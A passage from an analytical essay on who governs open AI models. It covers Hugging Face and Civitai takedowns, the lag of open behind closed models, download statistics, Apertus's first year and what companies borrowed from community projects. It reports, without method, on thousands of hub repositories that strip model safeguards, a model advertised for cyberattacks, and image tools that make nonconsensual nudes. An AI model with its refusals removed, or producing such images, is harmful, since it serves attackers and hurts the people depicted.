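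Hugging Face's later decisions about China's president, Xi Jinping, were much less open. In 2022 and 2023 the company removed models related to Xi, including one that apparently let users make him sing. The stated reason in 2023 was that the model relied on software whose license prohibited "religious and political activities". 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* found similar models of Joe Biden still online. Hugging Face had published the takedown request with details redacted, and after press coverage said it came from the rights holder. Gorwa and Veale say it remains unclear whether there was official pressure.

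Here the company enforced a license quickly and without going to court, which BigScience's members could hardly do for BLOOM. But it chose which violations to act on, and the license itself was crude. A Jain temple that used the same software to record prayers could lose its model on the same grounds. Gorwa and Veale argue that when licenses leave enforcement to a hub, they become a more expensive and less consistent form of content moderation.

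The hub has also removed datasets, sometimes to the benefit of a community. In 2023 it took down its copy of Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books, over reported copyright infringement. In November 2024 one of its employees published a million posts from the social network Bluesky, then withdrew them when users objected that nobody had asked for their consent. Other people soon uploaded larger collections. In April 2025 someone uploaded over 12 million works from Archive of Our Own, a fan-fiction site run by its own community. The site's nonprofit sent a copyright notice, and Hugging Face disabled the dataset, as the community wanted. The uploader contested the decision with a counter-notice.

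### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai, a hub for image-generation models, opened in 2022 with almost no moderation. By mid-2023 it prohibited suggestive images of real people, but its extra checks depended largely on uploaders disclosing that a model represented a real person.

In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced that it would ban all models of real people. Its users organized on Discord to save the models before they disappeared. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

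The payment companies, which were also unelected, got Civitai to adopt a rule that years of criticism had not produced. But the rule worked only on Civitai, and the models appeared on Hugging Face. Hugging Face already prohibited sexual content made without the consent of the people in it, but failed to enforce that policy.

That failure continued into 2026. The research group AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face and found that seven would produce a sexual image of a woman from an ordinary request. Only 3 percent of the tools had any moderation, as Stan (2026) reported in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) notes that the findings prompted scrutiny from regulators in the EU and Britain.

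### Why removals are inconsistent and easy to escape

Gorwa and Veale offer an explanation that goes beyond a lack of staff. A photograph is content, which a moderator can look at and judge. A model is both content and a tool, and a host can judge a tool on three different grounds:

| Ground for a decision | What the host has to find out | The Jain council's model |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | What the developer made it for | To explain a religious vow |
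| Actual use | What people have done with it | Nothing harmful, until someone reports a case |
| Possible use | What it could do in the wrong hands | It might encourage a depressed person to stop eating |

The first ground is the easiest to apply, since the staff can read the model's description. The second requires them to know what happens outside the hub, and the third requires testing and foresight. The council's model would pass on the first ground and might fail on the third, so the result depends on which ground the staff choose.

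A case from October 2026 suggests that a model's intended use alone does not determine whether a hub removes it. Hugging Face removed a model whose uploader had advertised it for cyberattacks, but similar models by the same person and others were still available in November. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the company did not answer questions about the difference. Researchers disagree about such models. A developer whose software removes a model's refusals told Stokel-Walker that the process merely produces "an answering machine", which people can use for legitimate work.

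Deleting a model from a hub is less effective when people have uploaded copies, because the copies stay up until staff find them too. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for keywords, used GPT-5 to sort the results, and identified 12,360 repositories (project pages) associated with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held original modified models, and more than twice as many, 8,164, held repackaged, compressed versions, often made to run on smaller computers.

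These figures matter for self-government as well as safety. If the Swiss decided through a public process how Apertus should respond to signs of self-harm, someone else could remove that behavior and upload the modified model to the same hub. Apertus's license permits changes, so the hub would have no license violation to act on. A community that wants the hub's help would have to put its rule in a license and persuade the company that runs the hub to enforce it.

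Gorwa and Veale counted only ten takedown requests from governments and industry in Hugging Face's public list as of November 2023. The list is a poor measure of removals overall, since it had no request for one of the Xi models. Gorwa and Veale recommend that hubs bring in outside expertise, because a small company can't analyze every model for every harm.

### An unelected authority or a shared set of rules

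Hugging Face's terms support the view that it is an overruling authority. Communities did not choose it and cannot dismiss it, and it can remove their work without a hearing. They had no vote on its sale to Nvidia, since the terms let the company transfer its rights and obligations to a successor without users' consent. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promises that the hub will support models from every developer and will not require Nvidia's chips. But by his account Nvidia is also the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub, so it would be setting rules for models that compete with its own.

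The opposing view is that the hub supplies some of the shared rules that a polycentric order needs and that separate groups would struggle to agree on. Common formats and license fields help a Polish team reuse a Swiss model, and scans for malicious code protect both teams. Some rules also protect people who belong to no project. A group that makes image generators could govern itself well and still harm a woman by using her photographs without asking. She has no vote in that group, so a rule on consent has to come from outside it.

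The second view is right about what the rules do, but it does not justify the way the company makes and applies them. Vincent Ostrom thought constitutions had to bind the people who govern. Hugging Face's terms bind its users closely but leave the company almost free to do as it likes. Shared rules also need to be predictable, and a developer could not learn from either the Xi removals or the October case what to expect next time.

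The company has been generous to the open projects, and there is no sign that it has ever removed BLOOM, Olmo, Bielik or Apertus. But tolerating the projects falls short of Ostrom's seventh principle, which requires outsiders to accept a group's right to make its own rules. The difference would show only if the company disliked a rule, as it might with the council's model. How serious that would be depends on where else the council could host its model.

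### Other places to publish a model

| Alternative | Who could still overrule the community | Main cost to the community |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | Alibaba, and the Chinese authorities | Different restrictions on speech |
| Self-hosting | The web host, payment companies and courts | Traffic bills and fewer visitors |
| University mirror | The university | The university may stop at any time |
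| Peer-to-peer sharing | Almost nobody | The community cannot withdraw or gate the files |

ModelScope, a large Chinese hub, is the closest substitute. Alibaba runs it and also makes the Qwen models, so its position resembles the one Nvidia would have. Chinese censors probably care little about *sallekhana* and much more about Xi Jinping. Neither hub is neutral, but they are subject to different governments, so a developer is safer using both than relying on one. Google's Kaggle is another option, though Google also makes its own models.

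A community that hosts its own files decides who gets them and when to withdraw them. Te Hiku Media keeps its Māori speech models on its own service, so no hub can remove them. The Swiss universities behind Apertus could easily host it themselves. A small foundation such as SpeakLeash might afford the storage but not the traffic from a popular release. It would also lose people who look for models only on Hugging Face, unless it kept a page there that linked to its own site.

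University mirrors could reduce the cost of keeping copies of models outside a hub. A mirror is an automatically updated copy of someone else's collection, and universities have long provided them for Debian and other free software. BLOOM fits on a single hard drive. But a mirror that copies every change will also copy a deletion, so it protects a community only if the university agrees to keep files that the hub has removed. The university's lawyers might refuse if the removal followed a copyright claim.

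Peer-to-peer sharing, in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another, protects models best against removal. After the Nvidia announcement, one user in a Hugging Face discussion called for an end to centralized repositories and promoted a new registry based on torrents, a common form of peer-to-peer sharing. AI-Radar's *Noema Atlas* describes another such network, meant for use if a government restricts certain models. But developers cannot control who has a model shared this way. Meta limited its first Llama model to researchers in 2023, but lost that control when somebody put it on BitTorrent. A language community that used this method to escape a hub's rules would also be unable to enforce its own.

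These alternatives would let almost any group keep its model available, so no single hub controls whether a model stays available, but they do much less to help people find the model. Hugging Face's main power is therefore over how many people find a model, which matters most to small projects that nobody would look for elsewhere.

Projects that keep copies elsewhere can also publish digital fingerprints of the files, so that users can check whether a copy is genuine after a removal. But only the company can make its recognition more dependable. It could give developers 30 days' notice and written reasons before a removal that isn't urgent, and let them appeal to a panel that developers partly elect. Urgent cases, such as sexual images of real people, would still need immediate action, with the appeal afterward.

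## How capable and how widely used these models are

A hub can help people find a model, but they will keep using it only if it does what they need. Weight, the other half of the argument about polycentric control, has three parts: capability, use and influence. Each has an obvious measure, and each measure can mislead:

| Kind of weight | Usual evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Scores on tests | Developers can train on published questions, and most tests ignore small languages |
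| Use | Downloads | Software fetches models automatically, and one download may serve one person or a whole city |
| Influence | Other developers' use of a project's data, tools or methods | Companies don't disclose everything they borrow, and a method can spread without its makers' values |

### Two gaps in capability

Open models are usually said to trail closed ones by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached an open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368.

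This lag grows every day until the next open release. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3. The measured lag also depends on which tests are used. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train on public questions, even by accident.

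The gap between open-weight and closed models was once much wider. SemiAnalysis scored models relative to the best result of their period, which it set at 100. Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o.

Companies made all of these models, so the gap mostly reflects how well Moonshot or DeepSeek competes with Anthropic and OpenAI. Fully open models, whose developers also publish their data and methods, are much further behind. The scores below use the version of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in use in October 2026. The first two come from Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the third from Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, and the last two from Artificial Analysis' *中規模オープンウェイトAIモデルの比較(40B~150B)*.

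| Model | Maker | Access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Open-weight | 55 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | State university in Abu Dhabi | Fully open | 31 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Open-weight | 12 |
| K2 Think V2 | State university in Abu Dhabi | Fully open | 11 |

K2 Think V2 was about level with a model that OpenAI released for free in August 2025, and far behind the leaders. The index's current version has no score for K2 Think V2, Olmo 3 or Apertus. Artificial Analysis' *Olmo 3.1 32B Thinkの知能、性能、料金の分析* lists no public service where a tester could send questions to Olmo 3.1 32B Think, which is one practical obstacle to scoring it.

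Indirect evidence suggests that Olmo 3 and the first Apertus would have scored no better than K2 Think V2. *K2-V2* (2025) describes K2 Think V2's base model as "the strongest fully open model" as of December 2025, although the model's own developers wrote the paper. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that works extensively with Apertus, estimated in Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the* that the first version was already about two years behind the best American models at its launch. His company has no reason to make Apertus look worse than it is.

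K2 Horizon shows that a fully open model can narrow the gap. MBZUAI, a state university in Abu Dhabi, released it in September as a family of six models with up to 375 billion parameters (MBZUAI, 2026). But a state university in a country without free elections is a poor example of self-government. K2 Horizon suggests that a rich sponsor can fund a capable, fully open model without giving users or citizens a say in decisions about it.

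Artificial Analysis adopted a harder version of the index in November, and scores on the new version are not comparable with those above. Kimi still scored far higher than K2 Horizon on it, 46 to 18, according to Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich von Modellen mit offenen Gewichten*.

The first 14 models in Artificial Analysis' openness ranking all score 89, and they come from only three makers: Ai2, the Swiss AI Initiative and the Abu Dhabi university. Each gets all 6 points for access to the model and 10 of the 12 for transparency, and the total of 16 out of 18 converts to 89. They lose the other two points because the licenses on their training data require attribution. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL comes next with 15 points, or 83. A company can therefore score almost as high on openness as these projects without giving outsiders any say in its decisions.

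Less computing power explains part of the gap in capability. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus, told Swissinfo that a drawback of openness is that a fully open project can't use some kinds of data.

The tests may also undervalue what Apertus does best. About 40 percent of its training text is in languages other than English, and *Apertus* counts 1,811 languages in all. *Apertus* also reports that the model matched or beat some open-weight models of its size on multilingual tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* leaves multilingual ability out of the main index and measures it separately in 16 languages, which include Swahili and Yoruba but not Romansh or Māori. A Romansh speaker could reasonably prefer Apertus to a model with a much higher score, though probably not for writing software.

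### What the download figures count

Downloads seem to show that power over open models has moved away from companies. The fullest evidence is in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, four of whom work at Hugging Face. They studied 2.2 billion downloads as follows:

1. They took the hub's weekly records from June 2020 to August 2025 and counted at most one download per user per day.
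2. They left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 models accounted for 97.6 percent of all downloads.
3. They took the 200 most downloaded models of each week, 2,875 in all, and paid annotators to record details such as whether the training data was public.
4. For many results, they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old.

The last filter deals with software that keeps fetching old models. For example, the automated tests for vLLM, a program that runs language models, download a small, outdated model from Meta that hardly anyone uses.

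The researchers then divided the downloads by who had uploaded the model (in percent):

| Uploader | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2 | 44.9 | 41.7 | 37.0 |
| Individual users | 16.5 | 34.0 | 39.6 | 38.7 |
| Universities | 9.6 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 9.2 |
| Nonprofits | 4.7 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Community groups | 0.0 | 7.9 | 3.8 | 9.6 |

By 2025, models uploaded by people without an organization had overtaken those uploaded by companies in downloads. This does not by itself show a rise in community-governed AI, because the person who uploads a model often did not make it. Many uploaders take a company's model and compress it to run on a laptop, or convert it for a particular program. Three groups that do this work, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22 percent of recent downloads. Compressed copies of a Llama model and a Qwen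 model were among the ten most downloaded recent models.

Suppose people download Alibaba's Qwen 30 times from the company's own page and 60 times from the page of a volunteer who has compressed it, and download Olmo 10 times from Ai2. The shares depend on who gets the credit:

| Maker or uploader | Credit to the uploader | Credit to the maker of the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 30% | 90% |
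| Volunteer | 60% | 0% |
| Ai2 | 10% | 10% |

The second column better shows whose values are in the models people use. The volunteer's compression of Qwen is useful, but it leaves the model's refusals and opinions largely as Alibaba made them. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen by March 2026, more than Google's and Meta's combined.

The study does not publish the table of uploaders with credit passed back to base models, but it applies that method to individual developers. The result is less one-sided than the invented example. Google, Meta and OpenAI still lose most of their share, while developers outside the top 20 rise from 20 percent to over 50 percent. The diffusion of power is therefore partly real, though those developers include small companies as well as hobbyists. The study lists ancestry information only for its sample of 2,875 models, so many repackaged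 models outside that sample may still count as their uploaders' own.

Even the truly independent work mostly involves models that don't generate text. Much of it began with Stable Diffusion, for which thousands of people made add-ons that imitate an artistic style. Text-generating models received only about a fifth of downloads in 2025. After filtering, the most downloaded model over the whole period was adetailer, which finds faces and hands in pictures and does not answer moral questions.

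None of the five categories describes how a group makes decisions, either. Universities and nonprofits, which include most of the projects that might pass some of the six tests, together had 14.3 percent at the start and 14.6 percent at the end.

The same study found that models with public training data fell from 79.3 percent of downloads up to 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. This decline makes it harder to check where the values of widely used models came from, but the figure needs careful interpretation. The popular early models were mostly small programs for sorting or comparing text, such as Google's BERT, and their data was public because companies published more then, not because communities were in charge.

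The annotation rules also make the fall look larger than it was. For an adapted model, the annotators considered only the data added during adaptation, and marked it as undisclosed if the developer named none. A compressed copy of Olmo would count as undisclosed even though Ai2 publishes Olmo's data. Compressed models grew from almost nothing to 12.2 percent of downloads over the period. Most of them probably come from models whose data is unpublished, so the decline is real but perhaps somewhat smaller than 40 points.

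Most people never use open models directly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* cites an estimate by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue that closed models account for 80 percent of usage and 95 percent of revenue. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. A month earlier, the Public AI Utility had counted about 15,000 users in its first week of hosting Apertus, though that count leaves out everyone who used Apertus through Swisscom or on their own machines.

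### Apertus after a year

Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, Swissinfo reported. Hugging Face's public count is less strict than the one Longpre and colleagues used, so the total may include many repeated automatic downloads. Deployments and adapted versions are more informative than downloads. Oleg Lavrovsky, the project's community lead, told Swissinfo he knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions. There are probably more deployments, since nobody has to report them to the project. Qwen has about a thousand times as many adapted versions as Apertus.

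Most open models lose people's attention after an average of about six weeks, according to Hugging Face. Apertus has held it longer, helped by the release of a second version in July 2026.

Apertus's clearest success is translation. Ticino's migration office benefits most from the canton's move to Apertus for translating official documents, because it handles personal papers in many languages and needs both accuracy and strict data protection. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy told Swissinfo that his company often prefers Apertus for such work and that it was "not doing charity". Artificialy builds on Apertus and so has an interest in praising it, but it also has to satisfy clients who could ask for another model.

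The Zurich digital agency Liip has published a more critical assessment. It runs ZüriCityGPT, a chatbot that answers questions about Zurich from the city's official web pages, in one version that uses an OpenAI model and another that uses Apertus. Liip's software scores every answer from 1 to 6 and counts anything above 3 as good. In summer 2026 Liip compared Apertus 1.5 with GPT-5.6 Luna in three ways:

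| Questions | Good answers from Apertus 1.5 | Good answers from GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that users asked each version (287 and 216 answers) | 59% | 87% |
| 25 questions from users, put to both | 76% | 92% |
| 20 test questions, put to both | 75% | 95% |

The first row has the most answers but is the least fair comparison, because the two versions received different questions. On the 25 questions both received, one version gave 23 good answers and the other 19, a difference that could be chance. On the 20 test questions, the versions also differ by four good answers.

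The comparison is also between two whole systems, each of which searches the city's pages and passes the most relevant text to its model. Liip used different search software for the Apertus system and gave the model half as much text, because Apertus cost about four times as much per token to run. The Apertus system scored 6 when asked in German how old Zurich was, but 2 when asked in English. Liip blames the search software, which struggled to match an English question to German pages. In another test, Apertus declined to name the mayor because the name was not in the text it received. That answer scored badly, but it is better than naming the previous mayor, as the first version of Apertus had done.

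These problems help explain Apertus's weaker results, but they don't make it a better choice for the city. A public office has to choose a system it can afford, and Apertus had less text to work from because it cost more to run. Luna is also the smallest model in its family, so a stronger OpenAI model might have widened the gap.

Apertus is improving, but so are its competitors. Its share of good answers to users' questions rose from 40 to 59 percent between its two versions. The share for OpenAI's models rose from 70 to 87 percent when the agency Liip replaced an older model with Luna, so the gap narrowed only slightly. Josef Kruckenberg of Liip told Swissinfo that the agency had not yet used Apertus in a client's project because it did not seem ready.

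Artificialy and Liip may both be right. A translator works from a complete text, but a city chatbot has to pick out the relevant facts and stick to them, and Liip found Apertus weakest at this. Lavrovsky says the team meant Apertus as a foundation for others to build on, not as a rival to ChatGPT. By that standard, AI Singapore's adoption of it is a better sign than the downloads. Teo said his team chose it for one version of SEA-LION because researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data went into a model.

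### What companies took from community projects

A project with few users can still matter if larger developers borrow from it. *Apertus* traces the growth of open language models to the release of EleutherAI's GPT-J in 2021. Companies have since taken data, tests and methods from nonprofit and volunteer projects:

| What they borrowed | Who made it | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Books3, a part of the Pile, a collection of training text | EleutherAI assembled the Pile | Meta, to train the first Llama |
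| Tasks rewritten as instructions | BigScience, for its T0 model | Google, to train its Flan models |
| The ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande tests | Ai2 and university partners | OpenAI, to report GPT-4's abilities |
| A program for running many tests in the same way | EleutherAI | Hugging Face, for its public ranking of open models |
| YaRN, a method for handling longer texts | Researchers from EleutherAI and Nous Research, among others | DeepSeek for V3 and OpenAI for gpt-oss |
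| WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations | Ai2 and university partners | Anthropic, to check how often Claude 3 refused harmless requests |

This is a strong record for groups with so little money. The tests may have mattered most, because developers try to improve what they measure. The record is incomplete, since companies have become more secretive about their training and may use community work without mentioning it.

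But most of these items are technical, and the people who made them gained no say over the models. YaRN works equally well in a model that treats the Jain vow of *sallekhana* as suicide and in one that treats it as a holy death. WildChat is the item most closely related to values, because it helped Anthropic find out when Claude refused too much, but Anthropic still decided how much refusal was too much.

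A community's influence can also spread its mistakes. EleutherAI included the books in Books3 without asking the writers. The writers again had no say when Meta used Books3 to train Llama, and EleutherAI could not have withdrawn the dataset from Llama if it had changed its mind.

Open projects borrow from each other more openly. Apertus learned from web text that Hugging Face collected and from instructions from EuroLLM. In June 2026 EPFL presented a medical system partly based on Apertus. This borrowing helps small projects survive, but if the borrowed data is bad, several of them share the same flaws.

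### Whether a marginal center counts

A skeptic could argue that even the well-run projects are too small to affect who controls AI. Relative size does matter in Elinor Ostrom's example of three fisheries authorities, which each fail one time in ten. If one governed 98 percent of the coast and the other two governed 1 percent each, most of the coast would fail whenever the large authority did, which is no better than having a single agency.

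If each authority governs a third, most of the coast fails only when at least two of them do. The chance of that is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or about one in 36. Most of the protection from having several centers therefore depends on their having comparable shares. For the public as a whole, the skeptic is right: if ChatGPT gives bad advice about fasting, the existence of Apertus will protect very few people from it.

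The large authority's mistake does not affect people who fish in one of the small areas. Similarly, what matters to a group is a model's share of the group's own use. Te Hiku Media's speech model has a negligible share of the world market, but it matters a great deal to people who want to transcribe an elder's stories in Māori without giving the recording to a foreign company. More broadly, Hugging Face finds that people mostly use models and datasets from their own region, often because these represent their languages best. That pattern includes models from national companies, so it is evidence for local models more than for self-governed ones. A local model can also lose its advantage if a large company's next model handles the language well.

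A small center might also serve as a fallback. If an American company cut off its Swiss customers, they could download Apertus and keep working. Liip had Apertus 1.5 running in its chatbot within a day of the release, so a switch can be quick when the surrounding software already exists. The city would keep the service but get fewer good answers.

A fallback for a whole country would need far more computing power than the 24 processors the Public AI Utility borrowed in Zurich. A customer who only wanted a replacement could also download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much more capable model from the company Moonshot. Apertus has an advantage for a customer who also needs to know what the model was trained on, or who objects to Moonshot's choices. No public body appears to have needed a community model in an emergency, so the benefit of having one as a fallback remains mostly hypothetical.

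The last argument for small projects is that they set an example. Apertus showed that developers can train a 70-billion-parameter model while respecting website owners' later objections to the use of their text, which makes it harder for a company to call this impossible. Nvidia's high openness score shows that a company can publish nearly as much as Ai2, but not that Nvidia was following anyone's example. The general trend has been away from openness, since models with public data now get a smaller share of downloads than when BigScience released BLOOM.

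There is even less evidence that anyone has copied how these projects share decision-making. OpenAI and Anthropic consulted the public without giving it a binding vote. No large company appears to have adopted anything like BigScience's rule that three fluent speakers could add a language. A company can easily borrow a test, but adopting that rule would mean giving up some control over its model.
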